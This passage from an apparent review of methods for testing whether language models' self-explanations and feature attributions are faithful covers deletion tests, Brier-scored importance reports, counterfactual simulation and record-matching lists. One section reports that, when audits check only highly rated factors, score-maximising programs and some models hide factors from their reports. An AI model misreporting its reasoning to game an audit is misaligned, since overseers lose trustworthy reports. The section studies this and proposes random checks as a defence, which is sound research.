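The first and third cases get identical scores, even though the model used the passage in only one of them. Deleting both sentences at once distinguishes the two cases, since only a model that already knew the answer would still give it. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider such stored knowledge a serious problem for deletion tests, because models may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word has been deleted. The advisor task could have a similar problem, since a model might recommend the same advisor for a blank profile, and every field could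 then appear sufficient. The formula for PS doesn't subtract this default, so a run with every field blank would be a useful control.

Testing combinations is the obvious remedy, but it soon becomes expensive. Eighteen client fields form 153 pairs and 262,144 possible subsets.

Redundancy and default answers may help explain why the necessity and sufficiency scores often rank features differently. Pawar and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two scores for the three features a model named. The average was only 0.18 to 0.35 in the advisor task, depending on the model, and 0.38 to 0.87 for risky prompts. A list can therefore do well on one measure and badly on the other.

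### Scoring a full report

When a model reports each feature's importance as a number, the whole report can get one score. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, define a factor's influence as the probability that the answer changes when a randomly chosen alternative replaces the factor. They estimate this from three replacements per factor, then compare the estimates with the report using the Brier score, a standard way of grading probability forecasts. The normalized score, which is 1 for a perfect report, is 1 − (1/m) × Σ (pⱼ − Dⱼ)², where m is the number of factors, pⱼ is the reported importance of factor j, and Dⱼ is its measured influence.

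In their example, the model must say which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired. Candidate A is a 28-year-old White man who has three years of experience in the field and is on time. Candidate B is a 35-year-old Black woman who has five years of experience in the field and is five minutes late. The job requires punctuality, and the model picks A.

| Factor | Reported importance | Measured influence | Squared error |
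|---|---|---|---|
| Identity (race, gender and age) | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Behaviour (lateness) | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Context (the job's requirements) | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Qualifications | 0.0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Framing of the question | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |

The errors total 1.00, so the score is 1 − 1.00/5 = 0.80. This is fairly high even though the model gave a high rating to a factor that had no measured influence and a low rating to one that was decisive. Rating every factor 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the decision, would have scored 0.75.

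Rating everything 0.5 is uninformative, but it always scores at least 0.75, because no measured influence can differ from 0.5 by more than 0.5. The five models that Zhang and colleagues tested averaged only 0.709 on questions like this one. Rating everything 0 can also score well. In another of their datasets, each question comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the evidence. If only those two influence the answer, a report of ten zeros scores 0.80. The models averaged 0.783. Scores like these need to be compared with those of such simple reports before anyone calls them good.

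The measured influences may also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues test the framing of such questions by reversing it, for instance from "more likely" to "less likely". A competent model should then name the other candidate, so a measured influence of 1 is unsurprising, and a model might reasonably not think to mention the framing. The measured influence of 0 for identity doesn't rule out an effect. If changing the candidates' identities altered the answer 30% of the time, three replacements would still all leave the answer unchanged in about a third of cases (0.7³ = 0.34).

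Redundancy also distorts the score. If two of five sentences each state the answer, changing any one sentence leaves the answer the same, so every measured influence is 0. A report that assigns an influence of 1 to those two sentences and 0 to the rest scores only 0.60, while a report that no sentence mattered scores 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that changing one factor at a time can't detect such interactions.

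Because every replacement takes another run, a company might check only the factors that the model rates highly, and so never discover the ones it left out. Zhang and colleagues show that this policy would also reward omissions if the model were trying to maximise its score. Even an honest rating lowers the score by Δ(1 − Δ)/n on average when it is compared with an estimate from a few runs, where Δ is the factor's true influence and n is the number of replacements. A factor rated 0 is never checked, so it doesn't lower the score. In a simulation, a program that maximised its expected score hid 36.9% of the factors. When the researchers set aside 10% of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the report, the program reported about 98% of the factors truthfully. Real models mostly followed the same incentives when the prompt listed the payoffs, but adapted much less when they had to work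 out the payoffs themselves.

### What replaces the feature

Pawar and colleagues tried three ways to change a feature. Contrast substitution replaces the value with a very different valid one, such as an income from the other end of the scale. Blank removal deletes the feature or marks it "UNKNOWN". Similar-value substitution makes a small change, such as moving to the next income bracket.

In the advisor task, with two Claude models, contrast substitution gave average necessity scores of 0.615, 0.438 and 0.322 for the features the models ranked first, second and third. Blank removal gave 0.531, 0.335 and 0.254. Both methods gave the same order, but the scores depend on the method. On another set of inputs, switching from contrast to similar values lowered the score of the first-ranked feature from 0.573 to 0.412.

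The results for the risky prompts are more worrying. Replacing the first-ranked risk with a different kind of risk changed the rating 70.6% of the time. Replacing it with another example of the same kind still changed the rating 31.1% of the time, and the figures for the second and third risks were almost the same (33.1% and 30.7%). Much of the 70.6% may therefore come from the wording or the model's instability rather than the kind of risk the model named.

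Contrast substitution also changes some values much more than others. On a scale from 1 to 10, it replaces x with 11 − x, so a client's rating of 1 for retirement planning becomes 10, but a rating of 5 becomes 6. The rating of 5 could matter a great deal and still get a necessity score of 0, because the test barely changed it.

Herrewijnen and colleagues stress that models can change their answers after trivial edits, such as removing a comma, and can even give different answers when given the same prompt twice. A fair test would therefore include runs with no change and runs with an irrelevant change, to see whether changing the named feature flips the answer more often.

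### Unnatural text and longer lists

Deletion can also leave broken text such as "A and film", and the model may change its answer because the text is broken rather than because a word is missing. Madsen and colleagues used a placeholder partly to preserve the grammar. They found similar results when the model wrote the redacted paragraph itself, which they took as a sign that the placeholder did no harm. This isn't very strong evidence, because both versions contain the placeholder. Tests of sufficiency are more exposed to the problem because they remove nearly everything, which can leave an unnatural input such as a financial client's profile with 17 unknown fields.

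Tests that count how often removing the named words changes the model's answer favor longer lists, because removing more text tends to change more answers. Doi and colleagues asked a seven-billion-parameter model to explain how it classified the sentiment of tweets. Redacting the words it named changed the answer in 12.0% of cases when it could name only one word, and in 21.6% when it could name any number. The longer lists may not have been any better chosen, so Doi and colleagues also compare lists with the same number of words.

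They also used occlusion to find the most influential word in each of a sample of tweets. Redacting that word changed the answer in only 34.2% of the tweets. A model that named one word per tweet could hardly do better, so its 12% should be judged against about 34%, not 100%.

### Holding the amount of text constant

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a similar bias in a test that researchers had introduced to avoid broken sentences. Instead of deleting a word outright, this "soft" test randomly blanks the numbers that represent it inside the model. A word with an importance score of 0.9 has a 90% chance of staying. The test then measures how far the probabilities of the next word have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

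H = (1/√2) × √Σ(√pᵢ − √p′ᵢ)²

Here pᵢ and p′ᵢ are the probabilities of word i before and after the change. Let H₀ be the distance when every word is blank. Soft sufficiency is max(0, H₀ − H)/H₀, with H measured when the important words tend to stay. Soft comprehensiveness is H/H₀, with H measured when the important words tend to go, so a word with a score of 0.9 has only a 10% chance of staying. High values are good on both.

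An attribution method that gives higher scores keeps more text in the first test and removes more in the second, so it can do better in both without choosing better words. Suppose one method scores five words 0.9, 0.9, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, and another scores them 0.81, 0.81, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.16. Both methods rank the words the same way, but the first keeps three words on average and the second keeps only 2.1.

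Huang and Chan correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that every method keeps the same average fraction of the text. In the example, squaring the first set of scores gives the second set, so the apparent difference in quality disappears. They repeat the comparison for many fractions because a method may find the few words that suffice but miss the rest of the evidence. When the methods they compared kept the same average fraction, none was consistently best on soft sufficiency.

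The correction would work less well on self-reports. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, ChatGPT gave five of the nine words and punctuation marks in a review a score of 0. Raising 0 to any positive power still gives 0, so the adjusted scores can keep at most four-ninths of that review. The test also requires access to the model's internal representations, which rules out most commercial models.

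### Explanations without a list of features

Suppose a model explains a loan approval by writing "the applicant has a high income". The input may contain no single phrase to delete, but one can still check whether the explanation is sufficient, meaning that the model would also approve other applicants with a high income. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) prove in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe* that if a model's answer can vary among inputs that fit an explanation, the explanation can be sufficient for one population of inputs and insufficient for another. For example, a high income might be enough for approval among people without debts, but not in a group that includes people who recently went bankrupt.

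Nguyen and colleagues' metric, SCSuff (self-consistent sufficiency), tests an explanation on inputs that the model itself writes. The model first answers a question and explains its answer. It is then given the explanation and writes alternative inputs that fit it. Finally, it answers the original question for each alternative, and the researchers compare the distribution of these answers with the original one. The explanation is sufficient if the answers stay the same. Unlike tests that plant a hint and check whether the explanation mentions it, SCSuff doesn't require anyone to guess in advance what the explanation might leave out.

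The model's explanations were generally insufficient, even though it had the advantage of choosing its own test cases. SCSuff scores were only weakly related to model size. Kalyvas and colleagues found a strong effect of size, but on a different task, since finding an edit that flips an answer doesn't require describing everything the answer depends on. An explanation with a low SCSuff score isn't necessarily false. The applicant's income may well have influenced the model, alongside other facts that it didn't mention. As with word lists, an explanation could score well by repeating the whole input.

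*The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective* (Zahedzadeh and Bahrak, 2026) tests whether shorter explanations remain sufficient. Seven models explained their answers to multiple-choice science questions, then rewrote the explanations to be 10% to 90% shorter. The sufficiency score was the probability that a second, small model gave to the correct option after reading the question and explanation. A program masked option letters and any option text copied into the explanations, to keep them from simply giving away the answer. Shorter explanations often remained sufficient, though very short ones did not.

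This score measures how much an explanation raises the probability that a second model gives to the correct answer, which is different from faithfulness. If the first model made a mistake and explained it accurately, its explanation would probably score badly. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because it tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the explained model's answer to a changed input. A less important problem is that the second model already gave the correct option an average probability of 81% in English without any explanation, which left little room for improvement.

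### Behaviour and internal computation

All these tests measure a feature's influence on a model's behaviour. Pawar and colleagues and Kalyvas and colleagues both state that their results don't reveal a model's internal reasoning, and Zhang and colleagues define influence relative to a chosen set of replacements. Measuring influence on behaviour is enough for many purposes. For example, a bank can test whether a client's age affects the recommendation by changing the age and checking whether the recommendation changes.

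Changing a model's inputs and observing its output is not enough to confirm a claim about how the model reached its answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that tests of this kind assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This assumption can fail, since the small network that computes 2 × 3 × 4 would get 24 whether it multiplied 2 by 3 first or 3 by 4. The two versions would also agree on any other inputs, so changing the inputs can't reveal whether a report that the network "started with 2 and 3" is true.

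## Do sentences or single words tell a reader more about the model?

Many people who ask for an explanation don't need to know how the model works inside. They want to know what it will do next. Counterfactual simulation tests whether an explanation helps with this, and it works for any explanation an observer can read, so researchers can use it to compare sentences with single words. It has four steps:

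1. A model answers a question, and someone obtains an explanation of that answer.
2. The same model answers a second, related question, and the researchers keep this answer hidden.
3. An observer (a person or another model) reads the first question, the first answer and the second question, and predicts the second answer.
4. The observer predicts the second answer again, this time with the explanation.

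The score is the gain in the observer's accuracy, Δ = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it. If an observer predicts 40% of the answers correctly without explanations and 55% with them, the gain is 15 points. A negative gain means the explanations misled the observer more often than they helped. The baseline without explanations is necessary because an observer can often predict a competent model's answer just by working out the correct one.

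Hong and Roth ran this test on 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage, and some questions in the collection look answerable but aren't. Three small open models from 2024 (Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B) answered the questions, and GPT-5-mini was the observer. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly, apart from minor formatting differences.

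The explanations in this comparison are verbalized computed attributions. MExGen, not the models, picked the sentences and words by altering the passage, and a template turned them into an explanation. Hong and Roth's results therefore apply to self-reported lists only if feature size has the same effect when the model picks the features itself.

### How MExGen moves from paragraphs to words

Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, designed MExGen for models that write text in response to long inputs. Such models are harder to explain than classifiers, because a written answer isn't a number that can go up or down. If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen uses the average log probability of the original answer:

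S(x) = (1/ℓ) × Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the altered input, and y₁ to yℓ are the tokens of the original answer. If the model returns only text, MExGen measures how similar the new answer is to the original one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that is given a passage about Beyoncé and asked where she was born. If the altered passage still contains "Born and raised in Houston", the model gives its original answer, which scores 1.0. If "and raised" is removed, it answers "She was born in Houston", which scores 0.4. If the whole sentence is removed, it replies that the answer is not in the context, which scores 0.01.

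MExGen first scores large units, such as paragraphs or sentences. It rescales the scores so that the highest is 1 and the lowest is −1, then selects at most k units whose scores reach a threshold. It splits these into phrases or words, leaves the other units whole, and scores the new set of units. This takes far fewer model runs than scoring every word. Suppose a passage has five sentences of 20 words each. Deleting each word in turn takes 100 runs. MExGen can use five runs to delete each sentence in turn, then 24 to delete each word of the most influential sentence and each of the other four sentences, for a total of 29.

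For SQuAD passages, MExGen splits only the most important sentence into words. An influential word in any other sentence can't appear on the list, so Hong and Roth's "most important word" is the most important word in that sentence, but not necessarily in the whole passage.

### A sentence helped and a word didn't

These are the gains in percentage points when each explanation contained only the highest-ranked feature:

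| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| One sentence and one word, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| One word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Fluent rewrite by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Model's own explanation, after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Model's own chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

For Llama, showing the observer the sentence corrected 265 predictions and made 61 correct ones wrong. Showing the single word corrected 58 and made 62 wrong, so it did not improve the predictions overall.

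Sentences still helped more than words when the lists were longer. Averaged over the three models, the gain was 13.8 points with one sentence and 16.9 with three, although adding a second sentence lowered the gain for Llama and Qwen. With one to three words, the average gain stayed between −0.3 and 0.7 points. When each list combined sentences and words, three of each helped no more than one of each.

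The prompt for the fluent rewrite gave GPT-4o-mini both the top sentence and the top word, so the rewrite should be compared with the template that contained both rather than with the single sentence. That template gained 8 to 9 points, and rewriting removed about three-quarters of the gain.

### Do words lack context, or does the observer lack the passage?

Hong and Roth think single words fail because they lack the context an observer needs. This is plausible, since "1805" on its own could be the year of almost anything. But a quoted sentence may instead help because the observer hasn't read the passage.

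Hong and Roth say that the observer reads the passage, but the prompts in their appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, in the second round, the explanation. One of their examples also suggests that the passage was missing. The observer was asked to predict a model's answer about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and guessed 1890. The passage apparently mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263, so an observer who had read it would have had little reason to guess 1890. After reading a chain of thought that pointed out that the passage mentions only the Western office, the observer correctly predicted that the model would decline to answer.

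If the observer couldn't see the passage, any sentence from it might help, whether or not it influenced the model. In another of the paper's examples, a model answers the question "Who patented a high-pressure compound engine in 1805?" with "Arthur Woolf". MExGen's top sentence says that Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented the engine in 1805. The top word is "Arthur", which the observer has already seen in the answer. GPT-4o-mini's rewrite mentions the patent but leaves out the 1804 invention. If the second question were when Woolf made that invention (a hypothetical question, not one from the paper), the full sentence would supply the answer, but the word and the rewrite wouldn't.

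The rewrites' low scores fit this account better than they fit Hong and Roth's. The rewrite about Woolf has plenty of context, since it states who patented what and when. If missing context were the main problem with single words, rewrites like this should have helped a lot, but they gained only about 2 points. The models' own after-the-fact explanations also put the evidence in context, and they gained only 3 to 4 points.

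Knowing that a model relied on one sentence for its first answer tells a reader little about how it will answer a different question, unless the sentence is also relevant to that question. The experiment also never deletes or changes the sentence, so it doesn't test whether the sentence influenced the first answer.

Hong and Roth have evidence that the choice of sentence matters. For Llama, randomly chosen sentences gained only 4.5 points, while MExGen's gained 16.9. Hong and Roth conclude that the ranking carries information about the model. It probably carries some, but the top sentence also tends to contain the answer to the first question. In SQuAD 2.0, that makes it useful for other questions, because people wrote the unanswerable questions to resemble answerable ones. For example, one asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, while the passage describes a proclamation in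 2014. The same question with the right year would depend on the same sentence. A tougher baseline would be a sentence that contains the model's answer, which a text search could find without an attribution method.

Neither account explains why adding a word to the sentence cut the gain from about 14 points to under 9, since the observer still had the whole sentence and its context. The extra word may have drawn attention back to the first answer, or GPT-5-mini may be sensitive to the template's wording. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama tests with DeepSeek-R1 as the observer, the gain from the sentence was 3.9 points with or without the added word. Words alone still gave no gain, and chains of thought still gave 17.9 points. Sentences therefore still ranked above words with a second observer, but most of their advantage disappeared.

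### Whose behavior does a chain of thought reveal?

Chains of thought had the largest gains, although for Llama they were slightly shorter on average than the quoted sentences in their template. Hong and Roth tested how much of this gain came from information about the particular model, by giving the observer one model's chain of thought and asking it to predict another model's answers:

| Model whose answers the observer predicted | With Llama's chain of thought | With Mistral's | With Qwen's |
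|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 24.0 | 19.0 | 22.8 |
| Mistral | 16.3 | 18.4 | 17.4 |
| Qwen | 20.1 | 21.8 | 22.3 |

Each model's own chain of thought was the most useful for predicting its answers, but only by a small margin, as the best one borrowed from another model always achieved at least 95% of the gain. Hong and Roth conclude that chains of thought mostly convey information about the task, with a smaller part specific to the model. They didn't swap the quoted sentences between models. If Mistral's top sentence predicted Llama's answers as well as Llama's own did, the observer would be learning about the passage rather than about Llama.

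Another of their experiments comes closer to separating the two accounts. They trained small "student" models to imitate the three models. One student learned only from a model's answers, while the other also learned to reproduce its explanations. Both then answered the second question in each pair, given the passage but no explanation. Training on quoted sentences changed the match with the imitated model by −1.0 points for Llama, 0.0 for Mistral and 0.2 for Qwen. Training on single words was no better. Training on chains of thought improved the match by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral.

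The rival account predicts this, since a student that can read the whole passage learns nothing new from a sentence in it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a student has to learn a general habit from the explanations, whereas an observer can use each explanation directly. The simplest way to settle this would be to repeat the main experiment and show the observer the passage both times.

### What happens with other observers and questions

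The gain also depends on who is predicting and what they have to predict. Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment that used yes-or-no general-knowledge questions without a passage. The second question was usually a variation on the first, such as "Do some birds fly?" after "Do all birds fly?". The observers were people and language models, and explanations helped both. The weaker of two model observers gained about 30 points from chains of thought and 32 from after-the-fact explanations, while the stronger one gained 15 and 16. The stronger observer could already predict more answers unaided, so it had less room to improve.

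After-the-fact explanations did as well as chains of thought there, but on SQuAD they achieved only about a sixth of the gain. Given this difference, any general ranking of explanation types is unlikely to hold. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* proposes a normalized version of the gain, partly so that the measure stays informative as models improve. It also reports evidence that models have privileged access to internal information. This evidence is more favorable to self-explanations than the SQuAD result, where a model's own chains of thought had only a small advantage over borrowed ones.

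In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for odd behavior in replies to real user prompts. In one case, the model Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. An observer, Claude Opus 4.8, had to judge whether an edit like this would change the model's behavior. The observer was given everything the model had read and written, and was tested both with and without extra help.

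Three tools that describe a model's internal activity in words gave the observer no advantage over reading the transcript alone. Karvonen and colleagues found the same with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as observers. The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behavior but rarely connected them. When the edit had an effect, one tool's output described the feature as the cause of the behavior only 0.6% of the time. A list of important words has the same gap, because it includes "max" and "min" but not what they made the model do.

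These results show how hard it is to improve on a capable observer who has already read the full input, but they don't show that sentence attributions would fail under the same conditions. MExGen changes the input, and Karvonen and colleagues excluded any tool that does so because the observer could use it to run the edit instead of predicting the result.

### Letting the reader choose the units

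In *CafGa*, Boyle, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object that MExGen relies on fixed levels and may miss important details in units of text that it never splits. Their program, also called CafGa, lets a user start with words, sentences or paragraphs and then mark any phrase as a separate unit. It removes random combinations of units, asks the model for ten responses to each shortened text, and estimates Shapley values from how often the answer changes.

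In the CafGa paper's worked example, GPT-4o-mini is given a description of a restaurant and a customer and asked whether to recommend the restaurant. The customer loves steak but won't eat raw meat, and the restaurant's only dish is steak tartare. The model's answer is no. When the units are sentences, the two with the highest scores contain the relevant facts along with other material, such as the chef's first trip to France. The user then separates out phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish", which also get high scores. The attribution's fidelity, which measures how fast the answer changes as CafGa deletes the top-ranked units, rises from 0.77 to 0.96.

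Part of this rise follows from how the measure works. Boyle and colleagues plot the change in the answer against the percentage of words deleted. If only a five-word phrase in a 25-word sentence matters, deleting the phrase changes the answer as much as deleting the whole sentence, but removes 20 fewer words. The higher score correctly reflects a more precise attribution. It shows that these phrases affected the answer, but not how the model combined them, so it doesn't establish Boyle and colleagues' suggestion that the model followed the right reasoning.

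Four machine learning practitioners compared explanations that other participants had made in CafGa, using custom units, with those of two automatic methods. On average, they chose the custom explanations as most helpful 64% of the time and MExGen's 28% of the time. With only four judges, this is weak evidence, and it concerns plausibility rather than faithfulness. In a larger survey by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, 88 practitioners had no clear preference between highlighted sentences and a mixture of sentences and phrases. The mixture got 56% of the choices, a difference that could be due to chance.

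Small units are clearly better for some purposes. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, note that sentence-level methods fall short when a user wants to trace a specific number, year or name in the model's response. Someone checking a wrong date in a report needs to find the date the model copied, and a 40-word source sentence may contain three dates. Their token-level method was 11% to 23% more accurate than the alternatives at this kind of tracing.

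The best unit also depends on how the scores are computed. *Tokengeist* (2026) compares methods that trace which earlier parts of a conversation led to a model's later actions. Methods that use attention weights, the numbers that determine how much each token draws on the others, did better with sentences. This is probably because attention often concentrates on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and averaging over a sentence smooths this out. Another method, AttnTrace, did better with words but needed far more runs. The comparison used a single model and only 20 conversations, but it gives some reason to doubt that sentences are the better unit for language models in general.

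### Brief and complete explanations

A quoted sentence includes every word in it, whether or not each one mattered. Longer prose explanations have a similar drawback. Siegel and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into texts in their study of 75 models, and found that longer explanations mentioned more of the words that changed the answer, but also more of those that didn't. In one case, Qwen2.5 72B had to decide whether a text implied that an older man was outdoors. Adding "greyish" before "building" changed its answer from "neutral" to "entailment", but its explanation mentioned only that he was sweeping the ground.

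Their phi-CCT metric is the correlation between two yes-or-no outcomes: whether an inserted word changed the answer, and whether the explanation mentioned it. It can be calculated from the hit rate h (the share of influential words that the explanations mention), the false-alarm rate a (the share of words without influence that they mention), and k, the number of influential insertions divided by the number of others:

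φ = √k × (h − a) / √[(hk + a) × ((1 − h)k + 1 − a)]

A model that mentions every word gets no credit, because its explanations don't distinguish between the two groups. But the result also depends on k, and influential insertions were rare. On one dataset, only 1.4% of them changed Qwen's answer. Suppose 14 of 1,000 insertions changed the answer and 986 didn't (the other numbers are invented):

| | Brief explanations | Long explanations |
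|---|---|---|
| Influential words mentioned | 7 of 14 | 12 of 14 |
| Other words mentioned | 49 of 986 | 296 of 986 |
| phi-CCT | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| phi-CCT if half of all insertions had been influential | 0.50 | 0.56 |

The brief explanations miss half of the influential words but still score higher, because there are so many uninfluential words that even a modest false-alarm rate gives the long explanations hundreds of false alarms. If half of the insertions had been influential, the same hit and false-alarm rates would favor the long explanations. Siegel and colleagues found that phi-CCT favored concise explanations in practice, and they attribute this to how few insertions were influential. A researcher who used only this metric might conclude that models should explain themselves briefly, even though the result partly depends on which words the researcher inserted.

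The paper therefore proposes a second metric, F-AUROC. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for explanations requested at several lengths, then measures the area under the outer edge of the points. A model whose explanations carry no information about which words were influential scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. The metric doesn't depend on how rare influential words are, and it doesn't reward a model for being brief or thorough by default. Larger models scored higher within each family, and models that were better at the tasks also tended to give more faithful explanations.

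Siegel and colleagues caution that this trend may not extend beyond such common-sense tasks, where a capable model can explain its answers correctly just by giving the reasons a person would give. Their metrics also test only whether an explanation contains the inserted word or a close form of it, so quoting the full sentence about the man and the greyish building would have counted as a hit, even if nothing in the explanation indicated that "greyish" mattered more than the man's blue clothes.

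## Are coarse feature lists more accurate than fine ones?

In their study of record matching, Teofili and colleagues found that coarse feature lists were no more accurate than fine ones, and on average slightly less accurate. This was true even though a coarse list seems easier to get right, since the model has fewer features to rank and doesn't have to work out which word in a field mattered.

### Scoring fields and scoring words

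For each pair of records, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B answered "yes" or "no" and scored either the fields or the words. The right answer is "no" for the Nikon D850 and D750 in the camera example. Seven of the ten datasets contain real records of things such as products, beers and restaurants. The researchers generated the other three, so the models couldn't have seen them in training.

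To test a list, they deleted the top-ranked 10% of features from each pair of records, then the top 20%, 33%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. Their measure was the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of claimed matches that are real and R is the share of real matches that the model finds. The faithfulness score is the area under the resulting deletion curve, so lower is better. These are the averages over the ten datasets:

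| Prompt | ChatGPT-5, fields | ChatGPT-5, words | Llama, fields | Llama, words | Claude, fields | Claude, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Step-by-step | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Worked examples | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The averages range from 0.15 to 0.32 for fields and from 0.13 to 0.29 for words (0.31 in the paper's text). Words did better in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth.

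This is weak evidence that fine lists are more accurate, because deletion works differently at the two levels. Some datasets have only three fields per record, or six per pair of records, so a tenth of a pair's fields is less than one field. Deleting one field can also remove anything from a single price to a long description. It is safer to conclude that neither coarse nor fine lists have a clear advantage.

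The results behind these averages also differed greatly between datasets. On the fictional books, ChatGPT-5's step-by-step field lists did much worse than its word lists (an area of 0.50 against 0.08), but with worked examples its field lists did slightly better (0.06 against 0.10). *LEMON* (2021), which introduced a LIME-style program for explaining record matching, also reports large differences between datasets for computed attributions. The program chooses its own unit size, which helped much more on some datasets than on others, compared with always using single words.

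### Perturbation methods did better at both levels

Teofili and colleagues ran the same test on LEMON and CERTA, two methods that change the input and measure how the answer changes. CERTA first looks for a third record that would reverse the answer. For the two Nikons, this could be another listing from the first shop that the model matches with the D750. CERTA copies values from that listing into the D850's record until the answer changes to "yes", then repeats this with many other listings. A field's score is the share of these reversals in which its value had changed.

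CERTA's average areas were 0.03 to 0.04 and LEMON's were 0.06 to 0.09, for both fields and words. The self-reports were clearly worse, though the comparison somewhat favors the perturbation methods because they pick features by changing them and seeing what happens to the answer, and the test works in much the same way.

The F1 score can also be misleading. If deleting features makes the model answer "no" to every pair, it finds no real matches, F1 drops to 0, and the list looks excellent. But the model had already answered "no" for the two Nikons, so its answer for that pair doesn't change, and we can't tell from the test whether "D850" and "D750" mattered. A low area is therefore better evidence about pairs that match than about pairs that don't.

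### Better prompts and longer lists

Teofili and colleagues conclude that better prompting helps mainly with field lists. Their significance tests support this for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, but the averages are less clear. Compared with the zero-shot prompt, worked examples lowered Llama's area by 0.08 for fields and 0.09 for words. Claude also improved more for words. Only ChatGPT-5 improved more for fields (0.08) than for words (0.03). In the significance tests, step-by-step prompts also produced more faithful field lists for ChatGPT-5 and Llama, even though the average areas rose slightly.

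The researchers saw no marked difference in explanation quality for the camera and watch records, although these are by far the longest of the real records, at around 200 words each. Llama's field lists are an exception. Llama matched cameras poorly even with the complete records (its F1 was 0.62), and its zero-shot area was 0.55, so deleting the fields it ranked highest reduced its performance very little.

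Quality fell sharply on the artificial dataset with 210 fields per pair. Areas ranged from 0.39 to 0.78 for fields and from 0.21 to 0.80 for words. The models may well have lost track of so many fields, but redundancy probably explains part of the drop. Deleting the top 10% of the fields leaves 189, which may contain more than enough names and addresses to match the records, so even a perfect ranking could have a large area. The perturbation methods also did worse than usual on this dataset, with areas from 0.05 to 0.35. Teofili and colleagues built it as a worst case, and few real databases look like it.

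### The two lists disagree

If a model scores the words in a record and then, in a separate request, the fields, the fields with the important words should rank highest. Teofili and colleagues checked this by averaging the word scores in each field, ranking the fields by these averages, and comparing this ranking with the one the model gave directly. Kendall's tau between the two rankings averaged only 0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and the prompt. Without ties, a tau of 0.06 means that the rankings agree on the order of 53% of pairs of fields, compared with an average of 50% for random rankings.

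Even the invented scores for the camera example have this problem. "D850" scores highest in the word list, but "Nikon D750" scores highest in the field list.

Some of the disagreement may come from the averaging. Suppose a model gives these word scores to three fields of a product record (the numbers are invented):

| Field | Word scores | Average | Sum | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title, 10 words | one word 0.9, the rest 0 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
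| Price, 1 word | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Description, 60 words | 0.02 each | 0.02 | 1.2 | 0.02 |

Ranking the fields by average word score puts the price first, although the title contains the word that mattered most by far. Ranking by sum puts the description first, because its sixty tiny scores add up, followed by the title and then the price. This is the exact reverse of the ranking by average, so tau between the two is −1, even though both come from the same word scores. If a model listed the title first, then the price and then the description, its list would match neither ranking, but it would match a ranking by highest word score.

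Researchers who trace a model's behavior to its training documents face the same problem. They often score each token and then combine the scores into one per document. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), two such methods wrongly picked short decoy documents when they averaged the token scores, and found only 5% and 18% of the documents that mattered. When they summed the scores instead, they found 85% and 99%.

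Shapley values add up to the model's output, so the natural score for a group is the sum of its members' scores, as *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) sets out. Self-reported scores have no such fixed total, and none of the three models seems to have run a real attribution procedure. No rule for combining their word scores is clearly right, but trying the sum and the maximum on the scores that Teofili and colleagues already have would take very little work.

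Teofili and colleagues report that CERTA's own field and word rankings agreed only weakly with each other, with an average tau of 0.15 for ChatGPT-5, 0.21 for Llama and 0.35 for Claude. Yet both kinds of CERTA list did very well in the deletion test. Two lists can evidently order the fields differently and both be faithful by that test, so a low tau doesn't prove that either one is wrong. The self-reports agreed even less than CERTA's rankings did. Averaging alone is unlikely to explain that gap, so some of the inconsistency probably comes from the models.

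A model's word list is not a reliable way to fill in the details of its field list. Cases where the field list puts the title first and the word list contains a high-scoring word from the title occur only slightly more often than chance would predict, so this kind of agreement does little to confirm either list.

### Citations work better with paragraphs

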